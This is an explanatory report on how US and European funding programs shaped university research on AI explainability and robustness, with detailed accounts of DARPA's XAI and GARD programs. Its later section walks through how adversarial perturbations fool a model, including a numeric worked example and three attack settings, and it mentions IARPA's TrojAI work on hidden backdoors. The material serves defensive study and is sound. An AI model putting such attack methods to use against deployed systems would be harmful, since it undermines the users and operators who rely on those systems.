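# How government and defense funding programs shaped university research on AI robustness and explainability

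## How does a government turn a worry about AI into university research?

Since about 2016, governments in the United States and Europe have paid universities to study how AI systems go wrong and how people can rely on them safely. Their concern is mainly with machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such a system can score very well in testing and still be hard to explain, easy to fool, or erratic in conditions its training examples did not include. Armies, intelligence services and regulators worry about this for different reasons. Few can solve the problem in-house, so they describe it in a public document, offer funding, and choose among the researchers who respond. Agencies differ a lot in who writes the description and who chooses the researchers.

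### The funders

The model for much of this is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, called the Department of War in its recent releases) created it in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. DARPA runs no laboratories. According to *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, it employs around 100 program managers, who conceive programs, choose the teams and can redirect or end their funding. Together they oversee roughly $3 billion a year. In fiscal year 2020, companies did 62 percent of DARPA's research and development, and universities did 18 percent, worth $668 million.

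The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) applies that model for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA dates from 2007, and it gives its programs' results to those agencies rather than deploying them itself. Defense Daily reported that most of the work IARPA funds is unclassified but its budget is classified, so any accounting of this research is incomplete.

On the civilian side, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for basic research across the sciences, most of it at universities. The European Union funds research through seven-year framework programmes, including Horizon 2020 (2014 to 2020) and Horizon Europe (2021 to 2027).

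### The terms

These programs share a vocabulary, and some of its terms are easy to confuse. *Robustness* is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or deliberately manipulated. A robust road-sign reader, for example, still recognizes a stop sign under snow or with stickers on it. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. For instance, pixel changes too small to notice can make a classifier label a photograph of a school bus an ostrich.

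*Explainability* is a system's ability to give users reasons for its outputs that they can understand and use. For example, a video-search tool is explainable if it flags a clip as "trucks loading" and points the analyst to the frames and objects behind the label. *Interpretability* is the study of how a model reaches its outputs, including its internal workings. A researcher might find the units in a vision model that respond to wheels, then switch them off to see what changes. A system can be explainable without anyone studying its internal workings. DARPA program manager David Gunning (2016) included one such approach when he briefed researchers on his new program in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which was to treat a system as a black box and infer a simpler, readable model from it.

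*Assurance* is evidence, from proof, testing or monitoring, that a system will behave safely in a stated setting. An example is a proof that a drone's learned controller never takes it below 50 meters in winds under 20 knots. The *counterfactual effect* of a program is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. If a program produced 100 papers and 70 of them would have appeared anyway, its effect is 30 papers. Nobody can observe the 70, so the effect is much harder to estimate than the budget.

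### One program, step by step

DARPA hires program managers from universities, companies and start-ups for three to five years and expects them to create programs. Hava Siegelmann, a computer science professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, managed Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program to defend machine-learning systems against manipulated inputs. Every program begins with eight questions that the agency calls the Heilmeier Catechism, as DARPA explains in *Structured for innovation*. They include what the program is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in the approach and what difference success would make. Outsiders can also email a manager with an idea, and DARPA advises them to use the same questions in a notice on its *commitment to small businesses*. The manager needs the agreement of an office director and the agency's director, but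 has far more say than a counterpart elsewhere in the government.

The agency then turns the idea into a solicitation, a public document that states a problem and invites proposals. DARPA mainly uses broad agency announcements, which set out research interests and selection criteria for all capable bidders, according to *Solicitation Methods*. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) describes an arms race that attackers were winning, as new attacks kept getting past new defenses. Training a model on adversarial examples was a promising defense at the time, but it was slow and worked only against small changes of a kind the defender had specified beforehand.

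DARPA briefed interested researchers on February 6, 2019, and posted the announcement on February 12. Abstracts were due two weeks later and full proposals by April 11. Eight weeks is not long to assemble a team, so the schedule presumably favors groups that already work on the problem, which affects how much new work can be credited to a program.

DARPA split GARD into two technical areas, the separate jobs for which teams bid. One covered defenses, including the theory of why models are vulnerable and the defense algorithms. The other covered a testbed on which to try the defenses out. No organization that won defense work could also build the testbed. The solicitation excluded attacks that steal private data, methods that only detect an attack, and military datasets. Teams could not invent new attacks to advance their own research and had to work from published ones.

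DARPA departs furthest from academic habit in how it chooses teams. Its managers may use peer review, in which other specialists judge a proposal, but they do not have to. In *The DARPA Model*, a former manager recalls appointing a group of government employees to review perhaps a hundred proposals. For GARD, the agency reserved the right to fund all, some or none of the proposals, set no award sizes in advance, and could split an award into options to take up or decline at the end of a phase.

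The winners, whom DARPA calls performers, may be universities, companies or laboratories. GARD's performers were to work through phases of 12, 18 and 18 months, moving from single sensors to several and then to combinations such as video with sound. They had to submit quarterly technical reports, monthly financial reports and their source code, and hold a monthly call with the program manager. They met twice a year for evaluation. A separate government evaluator, whom DARPA did not recruit through the solicitation, devised and ran the test scenarios.

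The scoring shows how precise this kind of commission can be. Take four accuracies: N for a system that nobody is attacking, P for the same system under attack without a defense, B for the system under attack with an existing defense, and M for the system under attack with the team's new one. DARPA's two main measures were

- Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) = (M − P) / (N − P), the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense wins back
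- Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) = (M − P) / (B − P), the new defense's gain relative to the old one's

Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90 to 10 percent, the old defense brings it back to 30 and the new one to 50. Then DFOM is 40/80, or 0.5, and DIBD is 40/20, or 2. These scores would have met the first-phase targets for images (above 0.3 and 1.3) but missed the second-phase targets (above 0.7 and 2). The last phase called for 0.95 and 3. For sound and video, the final DIBD target was 100. Since no defense can recover more than all the lost accuracy, a team could reach that target only if the old defense recovered less than 1 percent of it. Success therefore depended at least as much on how weak the old defense was as on how strong the new one was. DARPA said it would weigh the scores against the computing resources required and the nature of the attack.

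A program ends with the handover of its results to a user, which DARPA calls "transition." GARD's testbed had to be ready for transition by the program's last phase, in a form that other organizations could use. Researchers can also publish their results. DARPA puts no publication restrictions on awards that it classes as fundamental research, and it specifies in each solicitation whether the work qualifies.

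IARPA works in much the same way but puts more emphasis on testing. Its director in 2017, Jason Matheny, said that it reviewed contracts every six months to decide whether to continue funding them and spent a fourth of its budget on test and evaluation, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). IARPA (2017) told prospective partners that intelligence officials take part from start to finish. Matheny had come from Oxford University, and in Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps* he said some scientists take such a job because it gives them "the ability to create an entire research community that didn't exist before." He had an interest in claiming such a large counterfactual effect. The official who writes down the problem is often an academic on loan, so the government is not simply imposing its worries on academics. The Congressional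 Research Service notes that current and former managers recruit new ones, which may keep the choice of ideas inside one network.

IARPA's route to universities may be narrowing. Smith (2026) reported in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* that the five AI programs IARPA launched in April 2026 run through prototype agreements it pitched to industry.

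### Three other ways to commission research

In an ordinary NSF grant, the researcher chooses the problem. A professor writes a proposal, a panel of other scientists ranks it against competing proposals, and the program officer largely follows the ranking in deciding what to fund. NSF officers generally inherit their programs and must use the panels. Once the grant starts, no evaluator tests the work, and the professor can usually change direction in response to the results. NSF sometimes calls for proposals on a particular subject, as it did for the safety of learned systems, but reviewers from the field still rank them.

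A European call begins with a work programme, a published plan that the European Commission draws up in consultation with the member states. Each topic has an indicative budget and a list of outcomes the Commission expects. Consortia apply, normally with partners from at least three countries, so universities tend to join firms and research institutes. Independent experts score the proposals for scientific excellence, impact and the quality of the project plan. Policy therefore influences the research early, through the wording of the topics. Unlike a DARPA manager, nobody in this system is free to drop a team halfway because a rival's idea looks better.

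The Pentagon has its own program for universities, the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), begun in 1985. The research offices of the Navy, Army and Air Force publish a list of topics, and only US universities may receive the money. The Office of Naval Research's *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2025) listed 22 topics for fiscal year 2026, from fungal networks to hypersonic flow, including the evaluation and monitoring of large-scale generative AI. The offices strongly recommended that teams send a short white paper first. A typical grant pays up to $1.5 million a year for basic research, with no common test at the end.

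Military program officers still supervise these awards, and the Office of Naval Research credits the program's success to their "close management." The full five years of funding are not always guaranteed. In 2021, seven Army-sponsored teams got $1.25 million a year for three years, with options for up to two more, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps Seven Teams for Multidisciplinary Science Research* (2021).

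### The scale of the money

The Pentagon had more than 27,000 academic research awards, according to a May 2025 inspector general's report covered by Military Times. The inspector general found that the department had not asked for enough staff to check recipients' disclosures of foreign ties. The awards cover every field, and only some are for AI.

Competition for the larger grants is stiff. In the 2026 MURI round, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, reviewers read 451 white papers, asked for 74 full proposals and chose 20 teams from 57 institutions to share $150 million. That is about one team for every 23 white papers, and an average of $7.5 million per team over five years. *DoD to Issue $169M in University Research Grants* (Adams, 2018) reported $169 million for 24 projects in 2018, so the round has shrunk even before adjusting for inflation.

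Individual AI programs are of a similar size. Gunning expected DARPA's explainability program to fund 8 to 12 teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. Over the four years he planned, the total would be about $26 million to $96 million, not counting the evaluator or the team of psychologists. That is at most about $24 million a year, part of it for companies, compared with the $668 million that DARPA spent at universities in 2020. A Department of War release, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, gives a figure of $40 million for AI Forge, the newest program. Autonomy Global's *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* describes a much larger $2 billion bet on AI by DARPA in 2018, but that number comes from a report of a talk and covers all of the agency's AI work, most of which had other aims.

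Budget figures for individual programs are incomplete. DARPA's solicitations don't have to specify a total, and IARPA's spending is secret, so several cells in the table contain a reason instead of a number.

| Program | Sponsor | Years | Published budget | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA | 2017–2021 | No total in the 2016 briefing; about $0.8–2 million a year per team | Systems whose users can understand them and know when to trust them |
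| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | From 2017 | No reliable total | Safety evidence for machines with components that learn from data |
| GARD | DARPA | 2019 solicitation; 48 months planned | No total in the solicitation | Defenses against manipulated inputs and training data |
| TrojAI | IARPA | From 2019 | Not public; IARPA's budget is classified | Detection of backdoors, hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training |
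| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF | From 2023 | About $20 million | Learned systems with safety guarantees |
| Calls on trustworthy AI | European Union | Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe, to 2027 | Set topic by topic; no single total | AI that is robust, transparent, fair and accountable |
| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF | From June 2026 | $40 million | University AI research of interest to both agencies |

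## What did DARPA's Explainable AI program ask for, and what did it find?

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program ran from May 2017 to 2021. It funded 11 teams to build systems that explain themselves to users, and a twelfth to review what psychologists know about explanation. The teams ran user studies with about 12,700 people. Users generally liked getting explanations, but whether the explanations improved their decisions depended on the task and on how often the system was wrong. DARPA also dropped the common test that might have shown which techniques worked best.

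### Explanation before deep learning

AI researchers faced this problem long before the program. In the 1970s the developers of Mycin, an expert system that diagnosed illness by applying rules to test results, realized that doctors would not take its conclusions on faith, so they made it explain how it had reached each diagnosis. They could do this because the system's reasoning already consisted of steps that a person could more or less read.

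Military simulations had a similar problem. Debrief (1994) let simulated combat pilots justify their actions after a mission. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) used the name "Explainable AI" for a feature of Full Spectrum Command, a training game that the University of Southern California and the developer Quicksilver Software made for the US Army. The player commands a light infantry company of about 120 soldiers in a town and gives orders to its platoons. The software breaks each order into smaller ones. For an order to clear a building, it has one squad secure the perimeter while others assault, then assigns a floor to each squad, a room to each group of four, and movements to individual soldiers.

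By that point a player could no longer easily see how his order had produced what a soldier was doing. He might conclude that his orders made no difference, or blame the software for his own mistakes. So in the review after the mission, he could click on any soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what the platoon was doing. The answers came from the software's breakdown of the order.

Systems that learn from data have no such breakdown. Gunning cited both the Army game and the Mycin line of work as precedents in XAI's solicitation. He argued that the older systems were explainable but too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. The learned systems worked much better, but their users could not understand their internal representations.

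### What DARPA wanted

DARPA formulated the program in 2015 and spent a year surveying researchers before publishing the solicitation in August 2016 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021). Gunning managed the program until 2019, when Matt Turek, another DARPA program manager, took over.

The program was meant to help end users, who have to act on a system's output without having built the system. At the briefing for bidders, Gunning said such users would want to know why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Gunning and Aha (2019) say in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the agency chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" because it cared about whether people understood the explanations and about the psychology of explaining.

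The solicitation described two kinds of military user. One was an intelligence analyst whose software sifts video, images and other data and recommends items of interest. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, and the software becomes less reliable as conditions diverge from its training data. The analyst has to decide which items to report, investigate or drop. Gunning wanted test problems in which the reasons were not obvious from the video.

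The other user was an operator who tested autonomous vehicles, such as drones, and had to decide how and when to use them in later missions, including missions they weren't designed for. These vehicles would learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The explanation would come after the mission, much as in the Army game, and would cover high-level choices rather than the details of motor control.

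DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the program's public page, describes what "future warfighters" will need. In an interview for TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), Gunning said the agency likes technologies that also benefit civilians, but that there were "significant defense needs" for this one. In practice the work looked civilian. DARPA pointed bidders to public datasets and simulators, and the teams tested their ideas on photographs, cooking videos, Atari games and the strategy game StarCraft II.

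DARPA required each team to include a machine-learning group and a group in human-computer interaction, which studies how people use software, and to deliver both an explainable model and an interface for its explanations. This requirement probably changed university research more than the military scenarios did, because computer scientists who wanted the funding had to work with colleagues who ran experiments on people.

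### Three ways to get an explanation

Gunning's solicitation sketched three strategies and allowed bidders to combine them or propose something else.

**Deep explanation** modifies or extends a deep neural network so that it also produces reasons. Raytheon BBN, working with MIT, Georgia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin, built such a system to answer questions about images. The small units that make up a neural network have no assigned meanings, so the team used a method from MIT to label some of them. The method shows the network images in which people have marked objects and their parts, and a unit whose responses closely match the location of the wheels gets the label "wheel." When the system answers a question, it turns the most active labeled units into a sentence, for example that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. It could also highlight the relevant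 part of the picture, retrieve similar training images and give reasons for rejecting other answers. The explanatory sentence can mention only labeled units, so it may omit much of what produced the answer.

**Interpretable models** have a structure that people can inspect. The University of Texas at Dallas led a team that used tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees, to recognize activities in cooking videos with accompanying text. A hypothetical rule in such a model is "if a person holds a knife and there is a carrot on the board, the activity is chopping, with probability 0.9." Tractable models are restricted in form so that software can answer questions about them efficiently. Users could explore the model, correct it and add background knowledge.

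**Model induction** is the black-box approach mentioned earlier, which infers a simpler model from a system's behavior. Gunning's example was a method now known as LIME, which alters one input many times, tracks how the output changes, and fits a simple model that holds near that input. Charles River Analytics, a company working with the University of Massachusetts and Brown University, also tried to infer causes. Its software looks inside a trained system for traces of concepts that a user would recognize, adds or removes those concepts, and builds a causal model from the results. In the company's example from a game, a user asks why the software agent attacked, and the interface answers that the agent would have retreated if a particular enemy's health had been 50 percent higher. A method like this can work on almost any system, but its explanation is an inference about the system and may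 be wrong.

### The teams

Universities led seven of the 11 developer teams, and each of the other four had university partners. Some partners were abroad, in Amsterdam, Edinburgh, Toronto, Guelph and Delhi. The table draws on Gunning's November 2017 program update and on Gunning and Aha.

| Lead (partners) | Approach | Problem area |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley (Boston University, Amsterdam, Kitware) | Extra networks trained to explain the main one | Both |
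| Charles River Analytics (Massachusetts, Brown) | Causal model inferred by experiment | Both |
| UCLA (Oregon State, Michigan State) | Graphs that break a scene into parts, events and causes | Both |
| Oregon State | Programs in which learning settles only marked choices | Autonomy |
| Palo Alto Research Center (Carnegie Mellon, Edinburgh, Michigan, West Point) | Model of human thinking placed on top of a learned one | Autonomy |
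| Carnegie Mellon (Stanford) | Explainable reinforcement learning | Autonomy |
| SRI International (Toronto, Guelph, UC San Diego) | Networks that point to the evidence they attended to | Data analysis |
| Raytheon BBN (MIT, Georgia Tech, UT Austin) | Labeled units in a neural network | Data analysis |
| UT Dallas (UCLA, Texas A&M, IIT Delhi) | Probabilistic logic | Data analysis |
| Texas A&M (Washington State) | Simple model that mimics a deep one | Data analysis |
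| Rutgers | Well-chosen training examples as explanations | Data analysis |

The psychology team worked from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. Clancey, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, lists its members as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and himself. They had a year to summarize relevant research in psychology. They were then to build a computational model of explanation, meaning software that predicts how well an explanation will work, and check its predictions against the developers' results.

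The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. DARPA chose it without taking bids, as it did with the evaluator for the later GARD program.

### The experiment

DARPA's basic decision about evaluation was that no automatic score for explainability would do. Gunning and Aha argue that an explanation is only as good as the help it gives a human user, so somebody has to run psychological experiments. The laboratory, helped by the psychology team, gave the developers a template for the first round in late 2018, with four conditions:

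- The user does a task with the team's system, which gives no explanations.
- The user does the task with the same system, which explains every decision.
- The system gives only part of each explanation.
- The user works with a state-of-the-art system that was never meant to explain itself.

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanation, since everything else about the system stays the same. Partial explanations show which elements of the full one matter. The last condition can reveal a loss in performance that the others would miss. If a team made its model explainable by making it less accurate, its users might do worse than people with a better system that gave no explanations.

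The developers measured the model's accuracy and several things about the user. *Satisfaction* is the user's rating of how clear and useful the explanations are. The *mental model* is the user's understanding of the system, which experimenters can test by asking the user to predict what it will do in a new situation. *Task performance* is how well the user does the job. *Appropriate trust* is the user's ability to tell when to rely on the system. Gunning's plan also listed, as extra credit, whether the user can find and correct the system's mistakes.

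Trust and appropriate trust are different, though people tend to treat them as the same. In an invented example, software sends an analyst 100 alerts about possible weapons shipments, of which about 80 are right and about 20 are wrong. She decides correctly when she accepts a right alert or rejects a wrong one. Suppose we test her three times: with no explanations, with polished explanations that sound equally convincing whether or not the software is right, and with plainer ones that show what evidence the software used.

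| Invented figures | No explanation | Polished explanation | Revealing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alerts accepted (of 80) | 56 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong alerts accepted (of 20) | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| All alerts accepted | 70 | 94 | 76 |
| Correct decisions | 62 | 78 | 88 |
| Correct decisions if only 40 of 100 alerts are right | 46 | 44 | 84 |

Her trust, measured by how many alerts she accepts, is highest with the polished explanations. They improve her decisions from 62 correct to 78, but only because the software is right most of the time. She would have scored 80 by accepting every alert. The last row assumes that she accepts right and wrong alerts at the same rates after the software moves to a region where it does badly. There, the polished explanations leave her slightly worse off than no explanations. With the revealing ones she still makes 84 correct decisions, because she learned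 to spot the errors. An experimenter who asked only how much she trusted the software, or tested it only where it worked well, would miss this.

### What the program found

The 2021 retrospective is the fullest account of the results. The program's two managers wrote it with a DARPA contractor and Eric Vorm, who led the evaluation for the Navy. All four therefore had a stake in the program's reputation, but they are fairly open about what did not work.

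The common test was the most important part of the plan that the program dropped. Under the solicitation, all developers were to work on problems set by the evaluator in the last 30 months, which would have allowed a direct comparison of techniques. Gunning and colleagues write that it soon seemed more valuable to explore many approaches across many kinds of problem. Vorm's group instead developed a scoring system for the teams' user studies, covering among other things the choice of task and users, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis. This probably improved the studies, but scores for the experiments could not be used to rank the explanations, so the program ended without measuring which of the 11 approaches was best. GARD's bidders had numerical targets, whereas XAI's milestones were demonstrations, reports and software.

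The computational model of explanation also failed. The retrospective calls it "a bridge too far." The psychology team instead produced a descriptive model, in which an explanation changes the user's mental model, a better mental model can improve performance, and initial trust or mistrust gives way to appropriate trust. This showed the developers what to measure, but the model can't predict whether a particular explanation will help a particular person.

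The teams ran three main evaluations with roughly 12,700 participants. About 1,900 worked under a researcher's guidance, in person or by video call. The other 85 percent took part on their own, for instance through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online jobs. The evaluations therefore provided a lot of evidence about how ordinary people respond to explanations, but much less about trained analysts and drone operators, for whom DARPA had commissioned the work.

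Turek's slide presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)* lists several lessons from the studies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the user to need help. They were more useful when the system was wrong, especially in unusual cases. Reading them took mental effort, which could make performance worse. The slide cites a May 2019 report on the first evaluation, so at least some of these lessons predate the two later rounds. Turek gives no effect sizes.

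The findings fit together reasonably well, though. An explanation doesn't help someone who would have got the answer anyway, and it takes time to read, but it may expose the system's mistakes. The preference for explanations is weak evidence of anything else, since the analyst in the invented example might well have preferred the polished explanations.

Rutgers ran one of the few studies of professionals that Turek describes, working with GE Healthcare on software that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which is a common battlefield injury. The software explained its decisions by showing other scans, chosen by a method called Bayesian teaching, which selects a few examples that would lead a learner to the model's conclusion. According to Turek, the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition. That is good evidence that they had an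 accurate mental model of the software, but it doesn't show that their diagnoses improved, because a radiologist who can foresee the software's answer still has to know when to overrule it.

More surprisingly, Gunning and colleagues report evidence that explainability can improve a model's performance, although the solicitation had assumed an "inherent tension" between how well a model predicts and how well it can explain itself. They suggest that training a system to produce explanations gives it additional guidance, which pushes it toward better internal representations. Guided Zoom, a method from Berkeley's team, uses explanations to improve accuracy in a different way. It locates the part of an image that led to the classifier's decision, compares that evidence with the evidence the classifier used during training, and can then revise the prediction.

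| Accuracy, as Turek reports it | Birds | Dogs | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 82.3% | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| Guided Zoom | 85.0% | 88.3% | 88.9% |

The gains are small in percentage points, but they cut errors by 11 to 15 percent. No human reads an explanation at any stage. The result shows that tools built for explanation can be useful inside a machine, but DARPA had asked for something different.

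Berkeley also let people give a simulated self-driving car advice in the form of written rules. Turek reports that this made the car safer and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone. Giving advice is close to the error correction that Gunning had listed as extra credit. The retrospective calls the result "intriguing" and predicts that users will want systems they can correct. The safety finding matters more than the trust finding, because higher trust alone could be the kind that the polished explanations produced.

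The retrospective describes many unsolved problems. No single explanation suits everyone, because a doctor, a patient and a medical review board need different explanations of the same diagnosis. Software that could work out which one to give was still well beyond the state of the art. Measures of whether an explanation works were neither well established nor easy for developers to use. The best teams combined computer scientists with specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, but researchers often had to be pushed to work across fields. The program's promised final product was a public toolkit, which collected the teams' code, papers and lessons.

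### Two objections from outside

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this research has the wrong goal. In a 2019 paper, she urged readers to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Techniques like LIME fit a simpler model to a complicated one. Rudin argues that if the two always agreed, nobody would need the complicated one, so they must disagree somewhere. If the simple model matches on 95 cases out of 100, it gives a false account of the other five, and the user can't tell which five. Even when the two models agree, they may do so for different reasons. She considers such explanations unacceptable in a bail hearing or a hospital.

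Rudin also argues that avoiding this doesn't require giving up accuracy. She reprinted DARPA's chart of the supposed trade-off, in which deep learning scores high on performance and low on explainability while decision trees do the opposite, and called it fictional. Gunning's slides had, however, labeled the explainability axis "notional." An opinion article, *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, has since supported her view, citing recent research in which interpretable methods matched black boxes on tabular data (data arranged in rows and columns).

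The program partly addressed Rudin's argument from the beginning, since interpretable models were one of its three strategies. The solicitation's first example was a method Rudin had co-developed, which learns short lists of if-then rules. UT Dallas worked on models of this general type. Her argument is also weakest in DARPA's problem areas, because an analyst's video does not come in columns with meaningful headings. By 2021 the program's managers had backed away from the trade-off.

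Still, Gunning's 2017 update lists six of the 11 teams under deep explanation, an emphasis DARPA justified in its solicitation by citing the prominence of deep learning. That was a reasonable choice because users were going to get deep networks anyway, but it doesn't answer the argument about false explanations. An analyst deciding whether to report a weapons shipment is making a high-stakes decision, and the published results don't show how often the explanations misdescribed the models. The simulated soldiers in the Army's old training game avoided this problem because their answers came from the same task breakdown that controlled them.

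Tim Miller, an Australian computer scientist, had a different complaint. In 2017 he and two colleagues compared explainable AI to an asylum run by its inmates, because machine learning experts were relying on their own sense of what a good explanation is and so were building explanations for themselves. Miller also reviewed what philosophers and psychologists had learned about how people explain things to one another. He concluded, among other things, that people usually want to know why one thing happened *rather than another*, and that they expect a couple of relevant causes instead of a complete list. *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, a thesis from the University of Munich, takes the complaint about experts building for themselves as a starting point for studying users with no training in machine learning.

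XAI answered this objection better than it answered Rudin's. Gunning's 2016 list of questions already included "Why not something else?", and Raytheon BBN's system gave reasons for rejecting alternatives. DARPA hired psychologists, required every team to include specialists in human-computer interaction, and paid for thousands of people to try the results. Miller himself wrote papers with members of the psychology team from 2018 on, and one with Gunning in 2019. But the retrospective's remark about having to push researchers out of their own fields suggests that Miller's description of them was accurate. Most of the people who tried the explanations were also still not the users DARPA had in mind.

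### Do explanations improve decisions?

Later research gives little reason to think that explanations help by default. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (AIhub, 2023) describes a study with fraud analysts at Feedzai, a financial technology company. The analysts reviewed real past transactions from online shops, and the researchers knew which ones were fraudulent. For some decisions, analysts saw only the model's prediction. For others, they also saw an explanation from LIME or from two other popular methods, SHAP and Tree Interpreter, which estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction. None of the three improved the analysts' decisions.

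This study is close to the test DARPA wanted, since professionals did their normal work and the study compared the same predictions with and without explanations. It did not cover the techniques that the XAI teams invented, but LIME was the solicitation's own example of model induction. Fraud analysts are also a lot like intelligence analysts, since both spend their days sorting real alerts from false ones.

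In some experiments, explanations improve people's decisions, while in others they still have a negligible or even negative effect. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. People given both a prediction and an explanation may well do better than people with no AI, but the prediction alone could account for the improvement. Isolating the explanation's effect requires comparing them with people given only the prediction, as in DARPA's first two conditions.

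Measuring how well users understand a system is also difficult. Experimenters often test a user's mental model by asking what the system will do next and counting the right answers. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, three of whom list Oregon State, one of the XAI developers, as an affiliation, warn that traditional ways of scoring these predictions can be misleading. In a study with 69 participants, they tried an alternative measure called "Loss in Value" to find out which users the explanations helped, and when. Averages can hide these differences, since an explanation that helps half the users and confuses the other half can appear to have no effect.

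Recent work has turned to assistants that explain a prediction and answer the user's follow-up questions. Gunning had already written in 2016 that the interface should include a dialogue in which users could "drill down" into an explanation. Language models have since made such a dialogue far easier to build. As of 2026, there is still little evidence from objective measures, such as how many of a model's errors people catch, on whether these conversations lead to better decisions.

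## What did the programs against deceived and sabotaged models pay for?

Two programs dealt with mistakes that somebody causes on purpose. DARPA's GARD paid for defenses against inputs that an attacker has altered to deceive a working model. IARPA's TrojAI paid for ways to find backdoors (trojans) that an attacker has hidden in a model before its owner receives it. Both agencies first briefed researchers on the programs in February 2019. GARD produced free testing tools, but DARPA's public pages on GARD have much more information about the tools than about how well the defenses worked. TrojAI's managers published scores, many of them high, and said openly that those scores guarantee little.

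### How small changes add up

A very simple model might multiply each of 1,000 inputs by a weight, add the results into a score, and answer yes if the score is above zero. Every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the inputs are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. An attacker who knows the weights raises each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change raises the score by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, so all 1,000 together raise it by 1.0. A photograph that scored −0.5, a clear no, now scores 0.5, although each pixel has changed by only 2 percent of its range.

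Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because about half the changes raise the total and half lower it. The typical total is 0.001 times the square root of 1,000, or about 0.03. So a model can pass every test on noisy images and still fail against an attacker. DARPA left general noise out of GARD for this reason. It explained that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance.

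Larger images can make the attack stronger. With 4,000 inputs and weights half as large, the noise still adds up to about 0.03, but the attacker's total doubles to 2.0.

Close to any particular image, a neural network often behaves roughly like a single sum, and an attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate which way to change each pixel. An attacker without a copy can send inputs to the network and observe its answers, or build the attack on a similar one and hope it also works on the target. DARPA wanted GARD's defenses tested against all three kinds of attack.

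### Were researchers defending against anyone real?

By 2018 researchers had proposed dozens of defenses, and most tested them the same way. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change it by no more than a small fixed distance, and wins if the model gets it wrong. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found these rules in well over fifty papers and argued that they matched no particular security problem. The criticism came from inside the field, since coauthor Ian Goodfellow had helped write the definition of an adversarial example that the paper used.

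Gilmer and colleagues argued that a realistic threat model was missing, meaning a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. They looked for real attackers but found no convincing case in which the attacker's change had to be undetectable. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, because his viewers don't mind. A spammer writes the message from scratch and has no original image to stay close to. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of the camera.

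Researchers often justified their work with its best-known example, an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. But the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. The distance rule was also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet it usually counts as a large change under the rule.

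The other problem was that reported results kept turning out to be wrong. A paper's robustness figure comes from running a particular attack, and if that attack fails because its search got stuck, the defense looks strong. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defenses that Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and, in one paper, Anish Athalye had shown to be weaker than their inventors reported. Much of this is explained by whether the attacker or the defender goes last, since a defender who has already seen an attack can learn to recognize it, while an attacker who has already seen the defense can design around it. Some papers even reported that a defense did better against an attacker who knew more, which should not happen because that attacker can always copy the one who knew less.

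The first criticism seems right about security but less damaging to the research as a whole. Gilmer and colleagues accepted other reasons to study tiny changes, such as learning why models generalize badly. The standard rules were also exact enough for outsiders to check and refute claims, which is how the 18 failures were found. A vaguer, more realistic test would have made such checks harder.

### What GARD bought

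DARPA announced GARD seven months later. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Siegelmann, the program manager, said that the field had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities." DARPA's leading example was a stop sign that a car misread as a 45 mph speed limit, which Gilmer and colleagues had already criticized. But in the solicitation, DARPA conceded that researchers often measured robustness in simplistic ways that had little to do with security. It promised realistic scenarios, each with its own threat model.

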